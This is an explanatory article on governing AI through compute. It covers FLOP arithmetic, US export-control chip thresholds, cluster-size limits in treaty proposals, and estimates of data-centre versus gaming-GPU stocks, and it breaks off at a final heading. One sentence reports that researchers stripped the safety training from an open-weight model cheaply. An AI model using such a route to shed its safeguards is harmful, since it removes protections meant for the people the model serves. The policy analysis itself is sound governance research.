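# Governable and diffuse compute: which AI hardware can be overseen, and how the capability it enables changes over time

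## What is compute, and why govern AI through it?

Compute, short for computing power, means both the hardware that performs the calculations behind artificial intelligence (AI) and the amount of calculation a task requires. The most capable AI systems need buildings full of specialised chips, and several governments have begun to write rules for those chips. Some of this hardware is *governable compute*, which governments, alone or by agreement, can realistically locate, measure and regulate. The rest is *diffuse compute*, which sits in small clusters, offices and homes and is too scattered or too ordinary for anyone to oversee at an acceptable cost. Neither term has a standard definition. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) refers in passing to "governable" and "ungovernable" compute, and uses "industrial-scale" compute for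 the part that rules should reach.

### Operations, chips and clusters

An AI model does an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Most of it is multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) identifies as the dominant operation when chips multiply matrices. The numbers are in floating-point format, a computer's version of scientific notation, so each multiplication or addition is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

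FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. The two differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. People often confuse them because "FLOPs" can stand for either, a problem raised in the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"*. A commenter there explains that a figure of 10²³ for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, must be a total number of operations, because the fastest supercomputer of the time managed only about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

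Suppose a language model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) learns from 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token for models that use all their parameters on every token. Training this model would therefore take 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, is the usual yardstick for speed and can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion, which *peak FLOPS*, a reference page on chip speeds, explains is double because it counts operations that the chip skips when two of every four values are zero. No training run keeps its chips at full speed. At 30% of the peak, the share that Sastry and colleagues assume,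 one H100 does about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and finishes the job in about 400,000 seconds, a little under five days.

Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the estimate Sastry and colleagues use. The same single chip would need more than 2,000 years to do this much computation. At the same efficiency, 20,000 chips would need 39 days.

An AI chip such as the H100 is fast because it does many operations at once. Most AI calculations can run in parallel, as the forecasting project AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains, and a chip built for parallel work runs them much faster than the general-purpose processor (CPU) in an ordinary computer. Gaming graphics processors (GPUs) work the same way and can also run AI models. A cluster is a set of chips networked to work on one job. Training a leading model takes many chips and fast links between them, because the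 chips exchange results throughout the run.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100. The result for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This ratio is based on the chips' specifications and may not match their relative performance in practice.

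### Training, fine-tuning and inference

Training creates a model by processing a vast body of data and adjusting the model's parameters to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task or a style of answering. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the main training stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

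Producing one answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service answers hundreds of millions of people. The share of compute used for inference varies by company. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its AI workload. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which trains its own models, used roughly half its compute for inference in 2025 and the other half for research and training.

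A developer can keep a model's parameters, also called its weights, on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and anyone with enough hardware can run or modify it. This may not take much hardware. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, compared with tens of thousands to train it.

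### Why compute rather than data or algorithms

Data, algorithms and compute are the three technical inputs to an AI model, and skilled people produce and combine them. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for focusing on compute. The first is its importance. Researchers have found "scaling laws", by which a model's error on its training objective falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. The laws predict this overall error better than they predict particular skills, which can appear suddenly. Developers acted on the finding. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used in notable training runs grew by a factor of 350 million, doubling about every six months.

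Cheaper chips explain little of this growth. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which compounds to less than a hundredfold over the period. Developers got most of the rest by spending more to build larger clusters. Training runs have kept growing since, and the largest probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, five times the compute used for GPT-4, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

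Their second reason is practical. Compute is, in their terms, detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it comes out of a concentrated supply chain.

A large cluster is hard to overlook. Amazon's cloud division announced one with 20,000 H100s, whose servers alone would draw more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes. A cluster that size occupies an industrial building with heavy cooling and its own power supply, all of which need permits. But an observer cannot tell from the building what the computers inside are doing. Most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, and even a hall full of AI chips may be running a chatbot rather than training a model.

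Compute is excludable, meaning that people can be kept from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and while one customer occupies it, nobody else can use it. Renting makes exclusion easier because the user depends on the owner. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, so a handful of cloud companies could shut either of them out. Exclusion can also target a whole country, as when the United States prohibited sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations in October 2022. Algorithms are harder to restrict. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. A published method costs nothing to copy, and taking down the original leaves every copy in place.

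Compute can also be quantified, using the arithmetic in the worked example. An inspector who knows that a company ran 20,000 H100s for 39 days can calculate that it performed at most about 7 × 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers, whatever the company says about its models. There is no comparable calculation for talent. The paper's phrase "easily measured" is still a little generous. An H100's advertised speed is twice its real speed, the count also changes with the precision of the numbers, and Sastry and colleagues concede that methods for measuring training compute are not fully standardized.

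A few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes and that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design was above 90% when Sastry and colleagues wrote. That figure excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI now tracks five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that together account for the large majority of AI compute, and a regulator could still deal with each of them individually.

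Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs and the finished model on all four properties, using their judgement rather than formal measurement.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

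In most industries, the law targets harmful products and uses rather than ingredients. Proponents of governing AI through compute argue that AI is different because training a model takes far more hardware than running a copy of it. A single copy needs so little hardware that nobody can reliably find every copy, and someone could steal and run even an unpublished model. Some harms, such as those from a newly designed pathogen, would also spread far beyond the place where the model ran. If a government cannot police use well enough to stop the worst cases, it has to act earlier, during training, which requires a building that anyone can see.

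### What governments can do with compute

The paper groups the possible policies under visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. A US executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, required companies to report their largest training runs and clusters. Cloud companies could report similar information about their biggest customers without reading anyone's data. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that a cluster serving users has constant internet traffic, while one training a model mostly reads locally stored data.

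Allocation means steering compute towards some projects and away from others. The United States and Britain have set up public programmes that give academics access to AI hardware, and a government could favour defensive research in the same way. More ambitiously, governments could build a large public reserve of compute and release it or hold it back to change the pace of the whole field.

Some ways of enforcing rules on compute need no new technology. For example, a cloud company can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Other proposals would build the rules into the chip, so that it can connect to only a limited number of other chips, or stops working when a licence expires. In the most drastic version, a large training run could start only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues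 call such technical enforcement "highly speculative", and the nineteen authors disagree about which of these policies, if any, would be desirable.

### What the argument leaves out

Several of those authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues say that readers are right to be suspicious of this. Sastry and colleagues nonetheless acknowledge limits to their case. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with less than 10²³ FLOP, roughly a two-hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A model of that size with a dangerous capability would escape any rule written for giant clusters, and a rule strict enough to catch it would also catch many harmless models. Modifying a model after training takes even less compute. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with $200 and one GPU. Sastry and colleagues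 say governments will need other policies for risks of this kind.

Their first safeguard is to exclude small-scale compute and non-AI chips from regulation. People's computers hold much of their private lives, and a state that monitored all of them would have a frightening amount of power. The exemption also seemed to sacrifice little useful oversight. They estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and around one in 400,000 of all chips. Renting the hardware for a training run the size of GPT-4's would have cost about $100 million, which no hobbyist or university laboratory was going to pay.

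The exemption therefore carries little risk as long as small hardware can do little harm, but that condition is weakening. Methods improve and chips get cheaper, and each year a given level of performance takes less compute, which makes it, as Sastry and colleagues put it, "somewhat less governable". They reply that if extra compute keeps improving models, the best ones will still come from the few organisations with the biggest clusters, which governments can reach. That is a reasonable claim about who leads, but it does less to settle how dangerous other models will be, since a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a better model appears elsewhere.

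Both trends are already visible. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that the infrastructure for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated. It also notes that the Qwen3.5 family of open-weight models, released in February 2026, included smaller versions and official instructions for running them on local machines. A home gaming computer shares only one of the properties that make a 25-megawatt cluster governable, which is that its processor's speed can be looked up. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably no longer be feasible.

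## Which compute counts as governable?

Governable compute has no agreed definition, and the lower limits in rules and proposals differ by a factor of thousands. A US reporting rule, since revoked, applied to clusters of roughly 100,000 H100s or more, while a draft treaty published in 2025 would cover clusters of more than 16. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes among its unsolved questions which chip specifications show that hardware is suited to AI. It calls compute governance a blunt instrument because past measures restricted a broad range of high-end chips. Laws and proposals define governable compute by some combination of the kind of chip, the size of the cluster, who holds it and where, and what it is being used for.

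### The kind of chip

US export controls contain the most detailed chip test. A year after the October 2022 restrictions on sales to China, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the definition of a controlled chip in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revised definition is based mainly on two numbers.

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. On 16-bit numbers, an H100 scores 989 × 16, or 15,824. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the multiplier is half as large, so the score is the same. Performance density is this score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100's area is about 814 mm², so its density is about 19.

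The strictest controls apply to chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The density rule covers small, efficient chips, several of which could together do the work of a large one. BIS also considers whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centres, which matters most for gaming hardware.

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, the top gaming card when the revised rule came out, scores about 5,300, just above the threshold for control. Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, that scores just below it. The US government warned the company that if it redesigned a chip around the threshold in a way that enabled AI work, new controls would follow "the very next day", according to PC Gamer's *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia*.

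High-end gaming cards need a licence for export to China, but they can still get there under an exception, at the discretion of BIS, because they are not data-centre products. In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Erich Grunewald studied how much this matters. The cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar, but they do worse on large jobs. Grunewald estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times faster in 2025 and about five times faster by 2035.

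Grunewald then simulated a Chinese effort to buy as many cards as possible through 2035, under three assumptions about investment and enforcement. A well-funded buyer could gather hundreds of thousands of cards, perhaps millions, though better enforcement might cut the number to about a third. These cards would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the frontier, and would provide at most about a fifth as much compute as he expected from China's own AI chips. He advised BIS to keep the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, because chip designers could game every purely technical definition he knew of.

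The largest training runs now use several times the compute of GPT-4, so reproducing that model is weaker evidence that a developer can compete at the frontier. US policy has also changed since 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy* describes a later regulation under which China could buy chips 13 times more powerful than those previously allowed, with limits of 21,000 on total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth. The H100 is under the processing limit. A company that can buy data-centre chips has little reason to use gaming cards, but the Council expects that the regulation would block most sales if officials applied it faithfully.

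Grunewald's stockpile is also easier to classify than one or two gaming cards in each of a million homes. A million cards working together make a very large cluster, with the same need for power and cooling as any other. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think an international agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They argue that intelligence agencies would notice a state or large company buying them in bulk, and that controls on new cards would do little about small-scale misuse because nobody could recall the cards already sold. They accept that malicious users would have enough hardware for fine-tuning and inference, but expect them to lack the weights of powerful models. They would not lack the weights of a dangerous model whose developer had published them.

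Most proposals leave out ordinary CPUs, which are slow at AI work. In an AI server, one CPU often coordinates four or more AI chips. But the US export rule has no exemption for CPUs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concludes in *A Growing Yard* that the Bureau of Industry and Security probably never meant to control them. Designers have since added circuits for matrix arithmetic, and a few CPUs now exceed the rule's threshold. Among more than 900 AI chip products, CSET found three processors from Tachyum and one from Tesla that may need a full licence, and 13 Intel server CPUs that appear to qualify for a faster procedure. Companies use these CPUs mainly to run trained models. The South Korean cloud provider Naver, for example, has been replacing Nvidia GPUs with Intel CPUs for some applications.

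Leaving CPUs and gaming cards out of a rule keeps it manageable, but it also leaves a gap that researchers have not measured. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which analyzes how treaties on AI could be enforced, excludes both and leaves to later research whether such chips could be used to break an agreement.

The 2023 definition has worked fairly well for the chips it covers. Aarne and Petrie point out that widespread smuggling has replaced legal workarounds, which suggests that the line is in roughly the right place even if enforcement is poor. The definition has needed repeated updates, including a correction in February 2025 to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. A chip test also doesn't measure quantity, so one H100 in a university laboratory gets the same score as each of the 20,000 in an Amazon cluster.

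### The size of the cluster

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025, set a reporting threshold for clusters. It applied to machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. About 101,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers would reach that peak, so a cluster of 100,000 would have fallen just below the threshold. But the order did not say which number format to use, and on 8-bit numbers the same cluster would have been at almost twice the threshold. Amazon's 20,000 H100s were below it in either format.

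Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, had suggested a much lower threshold a few months earlier. In a 2023 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, he proposed a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, along with some knowledge of who was using them. It might start as voluntary and later become compulsory for cloud providers. Heim thought it could work because it would involve so few organisations. He estimated that fewer than 100, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering over 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. The registry would include Amazon's cluster but not a company with 4,000 H100s. However, the amount of compute that 5,000 chips provide changes as the chips change. Five thousand of Google's TPUv7s are equivalent to about 11,500 H100s.

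Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set a far lower threshold in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, and believe that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to work towards such AI. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as a connected set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed (15,824 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers) or memory (1,280 gigabytes). A single H100's export-control score is also 15,824, but only by coincidence, because that score multiplies one chip's speed by 16 bits rather than by 16 chips. Chips count as connected if they share a site, have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work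 together on a job.

H100s usually come eight to a server, so three servers in the same building would count as a covered cluster, but two, with exactly 16 chips, would not. Every covered cluster would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspectors, within 120 days of the treaty taking effect.

This definition includes gaming cards. Scher and colleagues see no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they add up the capacity of any hardware that could be configured to train or run AI. An RTX 4090 gaming card has about a third of the export-control score of an H100, and 48 of them in one building would cross the threshold.

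Scher and colleagues consider speed the more important measure, but they include memory to prevent illicit training across several sites. A chip's memory holds the model's parameters and the intermediate results of its calculations, so a group of slow chips with a lot of memory could hold a large model and contribute to a joint training run. The memory limit makes such a group a covered cluster even if its speed alone would not.

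Koopmanschap and Barten compare this threshold with those in two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and co-authors and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Both would require licenses for clusters above a certain speed and ban clusters above a speed a hundred times higher. The table converts each threshold into an equivalent number of H100s, based on their 16-bit speed.

| Rule or proposal | Lowest line | Approximate number of H100s | What happens above it |
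|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second | 101,000 | The owner reports the cluster |
| Heim | 5,000 chips | 5,000, if all are H100s | The holder joins a registry |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 | The cluster needs a licence |
| Miotti and co-authors | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | The cluster needs a licence |
| Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | The cluster goes into a monitored facility |

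The thresholds differ so much partly because they serve different purposes. The executive order was meant to keep the government informed about the very largest projects, so it could still work if it missed a smaller one. A treaty meant to stop dangerous training everywhere has to account for what the largest exempt cluster could achieve.

For Scher and colleagues that cluster is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. Suppose the owner runs them for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers:

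16 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 4.9 × 10²² FLOP

The next table compares this total with the training compute of some known models. The figures for the two Llama models and GPT-3 assume six operations per parameter per token. For example, Meta trained its first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about a trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or 4.2 × 10²² FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Possible in 90 days? |
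|---|---|---|---|
| One billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours | Yes |
| LLaMA 7B (Meta, 2023) | 4.2 × 10²² | 77 days | Yes |
| Llama 2 7B (Meta, 2023) | 8.4 × 10²² | 154 days | No |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 1.5 years | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 15 years | No |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 25 years | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 100 years | No |

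The largest exempt cluster could have trained a small language model of early 2023 but nothing close to the frontier. Assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed, Scher and colleagues find that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where their treaty starts to require monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where it bans training. With 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed, the same totals take about 18 days and five years. Under either set of assumptions, banned training is impractical on exempt hardware, at least with today's methods.

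A small cluster can run models that it could not practically train. The parameters of gpt-oss-120B take up about 240 gigabytes at 16 bits each, less than a fifth of the memory on 16 H100s. OpenAI has published the weights, so hardware that would need 25 years to train this model could start running it the same day. A size limit is also hard to apply to training pooled across several small sites. The draft treaty treats them as one cluster if they work together, but inspectors would have to discover that they were doing so.

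### Who holds it, and where

Some rules depend on the owner or the location rather than the hardware. An H100 bound for a data centre in China needs a US export licence, but the same chip bound for one in Britain does not. A chip's user may be in a different country from the chip. Grunewald lists cloud services in Western and third countries as one way Chinese developers might get compute without importing chips.

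An export licence also covers only the moment of sale. The Chip Security Act, which was before the US Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Heim prefers that customers rent chips from cloud companies, because a chip is much harder to control once it has left the country.

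It is usually easier to find out who owns a chip than exactly where it is. Aarne and Petrie expect that a census could cover nearly all data-centre AI chips, because a few multinational companies hold most of them and already keep records for export control. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of these chips to an owner but has identified the buildings for only 15% of them. The 15% figure is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and a government with legal powers should do better. Knowing that a cloud company owns a chip still helps a regulator a lot, because the company has an address, accounts and a business it could lose.

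Records are least reliable when the holder is a government. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state could press companies to falsify them, and that nobody could conclusively rule out a secret government data centre. For individual owners, Scher and colleagues ask countries only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. They do not expect many loose chips to remain unaccounted for once officials have catalogued the clusters.

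### What it is doing

A supercomputer can train a language model one week and simulate the climate the next. If the danger lies in training, a rule on training runs, rather than on the machine, interferes least with other uses. The draft treaty defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes fine-tuning an existing model but not prompting it, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

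This is the most precise of the four tests in theory and the hardest to apply. Heim points out that cloud companies know how many chips a customer has rented and for how many hours, but little else, and that their business depends on this. Netflix, for example, rents computers from Amazon, a competitor in video streaming, because it trusts that Amazon cannot see its work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* leaves open whether an observer could reliably tell training, inference and non-AI work apart from outward signs such as patterns of processor use. Policymakers have tended to overlook this difficulty, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that policies which rely on hardware controls assume the controls are feasible without demonstrating it.

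Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. They hope mechanisms built into the hardware will later do much of this work remotely, but think developing them could take another two to five years.

Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common method of improving models after their initial training, the model produces many answers and developers adjust its parameters according to how good the answers were. Much of the computation in this kind of training is therefore inference. A rule aimed at training does not stop someone from using a finished model to cause harm.

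Regulators can't check how a cluster is being used until they have found it through its hardware type, size or owner, so the other three tests limit how much compute a test of use can cover.

### What a lower line costs

Sastry and colleagues proposed exempting small-scale compute, which was easy to defend in 2024, when US rules applied only to large companies. A threshold of 16 H100s would apply to much smaller owners. Few individuals have half a million dollars' worth of chips, but a university department or a small AI company could easily own three servers.

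Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip threshold by weighing the risk from exempt clusters against the difficulty of finding covered ones. They judge that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may become quite difficult to find. They accept that the threshold will be hard to enforce and might still have to fall to eight chips, which would let people keep at most one standard server without declaring it.

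Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that satellite images reliably show data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They caution that this figure rests on a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Including smaller data centres also greatly increases the number of sites to check. They cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Most of these buildings contain no large AI cluster, but an inspector would need a way to rule them out.

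As the line falls to include smaller clusters, oversight becomes more intrusive. Satellite images and building permits are enough to find the largest sites. For small clusters, Scher and colleagues expect governments to use compulsory reporting, sales and financial records, interviews with technicians and, if they suspect concealment, criminal investigation. Some owners would have to move their machines into a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome because cloud customers already work this way, but a company that bought its own servers to keep its data on the premises might disagree.

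If the threshold for governable compute were lowered to a single H100-equivalent, three RTX 4090s would reach it, and a regulator would have to look inside homes. Officials could physically count the graphics cards there, so whether compute is governable also depends on how much cost and intrusion a government will accept. Two governments with the same technology could therefore reasonably set different thresholds.

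## How much compute is on each side of the line?

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with the combined speed of about 20 million H100s, and about 16 million H100s' worth was probably running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The lower figure assumes that chips take three months to install after a sale. Diffuse compute is much harder to count, but a rough calculation, set out below, puts the world's gaming cards, well-equipped personal computers and small clusters at about 7 million H100-equivalents. The true figure could easily be a third of that or three times as much. Almost none of this diffuse hardware could work together on one job, so the two totals are less comparable than they look.

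### The stock in data centres

The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for H100s.

These rates allow a rough update. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025, which add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

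| Designer | Shipped in the last quarter of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

If shipments kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the next three quarters added about 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million H100-equivalents, bringing the total to roughly 42 million by the end of September 2026. Shipments of Google's chips provide a partial check on this projection. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is 22% of the projected 9 million, the same as Google's share in the table.

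A regulator could track almost 90% of new chips from the factory through Nvidia's and Google's records. The buyers are concentrated too. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of those to chips Google designed itself.

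Much of this hardware is not used for leading AI models. Epoch AI's median estimates for five top developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, less than two-fifths of what was running. The owners use the rest for tasks such as choosing advertisements and ranking posts, or rent it to other customers. A rule on the five big owners would therefore affect many ordinary businesses, but it would also cover most of the compute that the leading developers rent.

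The largest data centres are growing faster than the total stock of AI compute. In September 2024 the largest, Colossus 1, had the capacity of about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI calculates that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since. By mid-2026 a site at New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic at a cost of $35 billion, had the capacity of about 700,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it.

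Researchers are also getting better at finding data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten could report locations for only 15% of AI compute, but by September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of it at 86 sites. Epoch AI is a research group and found these sites without legal powers. If the world total was then about 40 million H100-equivalents, the average site on the list held around 200,000. The rest is probably harder to find, because large sites are the easiest to spot.

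### Which countries have it

Estimates of China's share of AI compute vary with the method of counting. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and co-authors, counts individual machines and places about 75% of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China, with only marginal roles for Britain, Germany and Japan. The share of these machines owned by companies, rather than governments or universities, is growing. Epoch AI's newer estimate, based on customs records, is that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. In Epoch AI's ownership data, Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025.

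The estimates differ partly because China's share has fallen over time, so older datasets show a higher share. Counts by location also differ from counts by ownership, because a Chinese company may rent chips in another country and an American company may build a data centre abroad. The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points on Epoch AI's central estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data on large clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little is known about the country's computing infrastructure. All three methods put the United States far ahead, but a negotiator could not learn from public sources whether China had 1 million or 3 million H100-equivalents.

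### How reliable the counts are

Nvidia does not regularly publish how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates sales by dividing the company's AI hardware revenue by an estimated average price. Revenue from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, comes to about $126 billion, which would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China, which fits the higher price better. For the next generation, Blackwell, Epoch AI's method gives about 2.5 million chips, while Huang's statement implies 3 million.

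An error of 15% on the best-documented company is respectable. There is less evidence for the others, and Epoch AI is least sure about Amazon, whose volumes it estimates mainly from indirect evidence. For most individual chips, the top of its 90% interval is about twice the bottom. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters little while the stock is growing so fast.

Assigning chips to owners requires further guesswork. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on analysts' estimates of who bought what, counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, and lists a significant minority of chips under "Other". Most public figures come from Epoch AI or build on its data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

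### Gaming cards, personal computers and small clusters

Epoch AI's count excludes gaming GPUs, so an estimate of the diffuse stock has to start from assumptions. An RTX 4090 has about a third of the H100's export-control score, and an ordinary gaming card has perhaps a twentieth. Suppose 100 million computers contain an ordinary card recent enough to run AI models, and 5 million contain one in the RTX 4090's class.

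Some newer personal computers let the main processor and the graphics processor share one large pool of memory, often 128 gigabytes or more. These computers are much slower than an H100 but can hold models too large for any gaming card. Suppose there are 5 million of them, each a twentieth as fast as an H100.

Epoch AI's total of 20 million already includes small clusters of data-centre chips. The five big American owners hold 71% of that total, which leaves 5.8 million. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures quoted in chipbriefing's *Weekly*, and SpaceXAI used about 0.6 million. At most about 4 million remain for everyone else, including sizeable cloud companies. Suppose a tenth of these are in clusters of 16 chips or fewer.

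| Hardware | Assumed number | Speed of each, in H100s | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gaming cards | 100 million | 1/20 | 5.0 million |
| Top gaming cards | 5 million | 1/3 | 1.7 million |
| Computers with large shared memory | 5 million | 1/20 | 0.25 million |
| AI chips in small clusters | 400,000 | 1 | 0.4 million |
| **Total** | | | **about 7.3 million** |

Every number in the second column is an estimate rather than a count. If the total is wrong by up to a factor of three in either direction, the diffuse stock was between 2.4 and 22 million H100-equivalents, or between an eighth of the data-centre stock at the end of 2025 and slightly more than all of it. Most of the uncertainty is in the first row, which depends on how many people own a modest gaming card. This greatly affects the total but has little effect on the danger, because these machines are the least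 capable.

The diffuse stock almost certainly grows more slowly than the stock in data centres. People keep a graphics card for years, and its replacement is faster only by a modest multiple. To keep up with data centres in 2025, gaming hardware would have had to triple in total speed that year. The diffuse share of the world's compute is therefore probably falling, even though the amount is rising.

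### Why a million gaming cards are not a data centre

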